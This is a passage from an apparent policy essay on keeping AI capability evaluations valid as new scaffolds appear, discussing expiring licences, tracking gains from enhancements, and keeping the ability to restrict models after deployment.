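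One reply is that a test result only has to stay valid for a limited time. If a licence expires after six months, testers only have to account for scaffolds that people might invent in that time, and most new scaffolds are variations on known ones. A sudden breakthrough could still come before the licence expires, though a shorter licence makes this less likely.

To help developers set safety margins, Davidson and colleagues propose tracking how the gain from the best enhancements grows over time. Testers could take models whose weights have not changed for a year or two, run them in the best current scaffolds and compare the results with those of the original tests. This would measure the gain that a margin has to cover, but only for the fields and models tested.

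A third response is to keep the ability to restrict the model after deployment. If a new scaffold makes a model dangerous, a company that runs the model on its own servers can limit its inference compute, remove tools or withdraw access. Nobody can do these things for a model with public weights, so the margin chosen before release has to cover every scaffold people will ever build around it.
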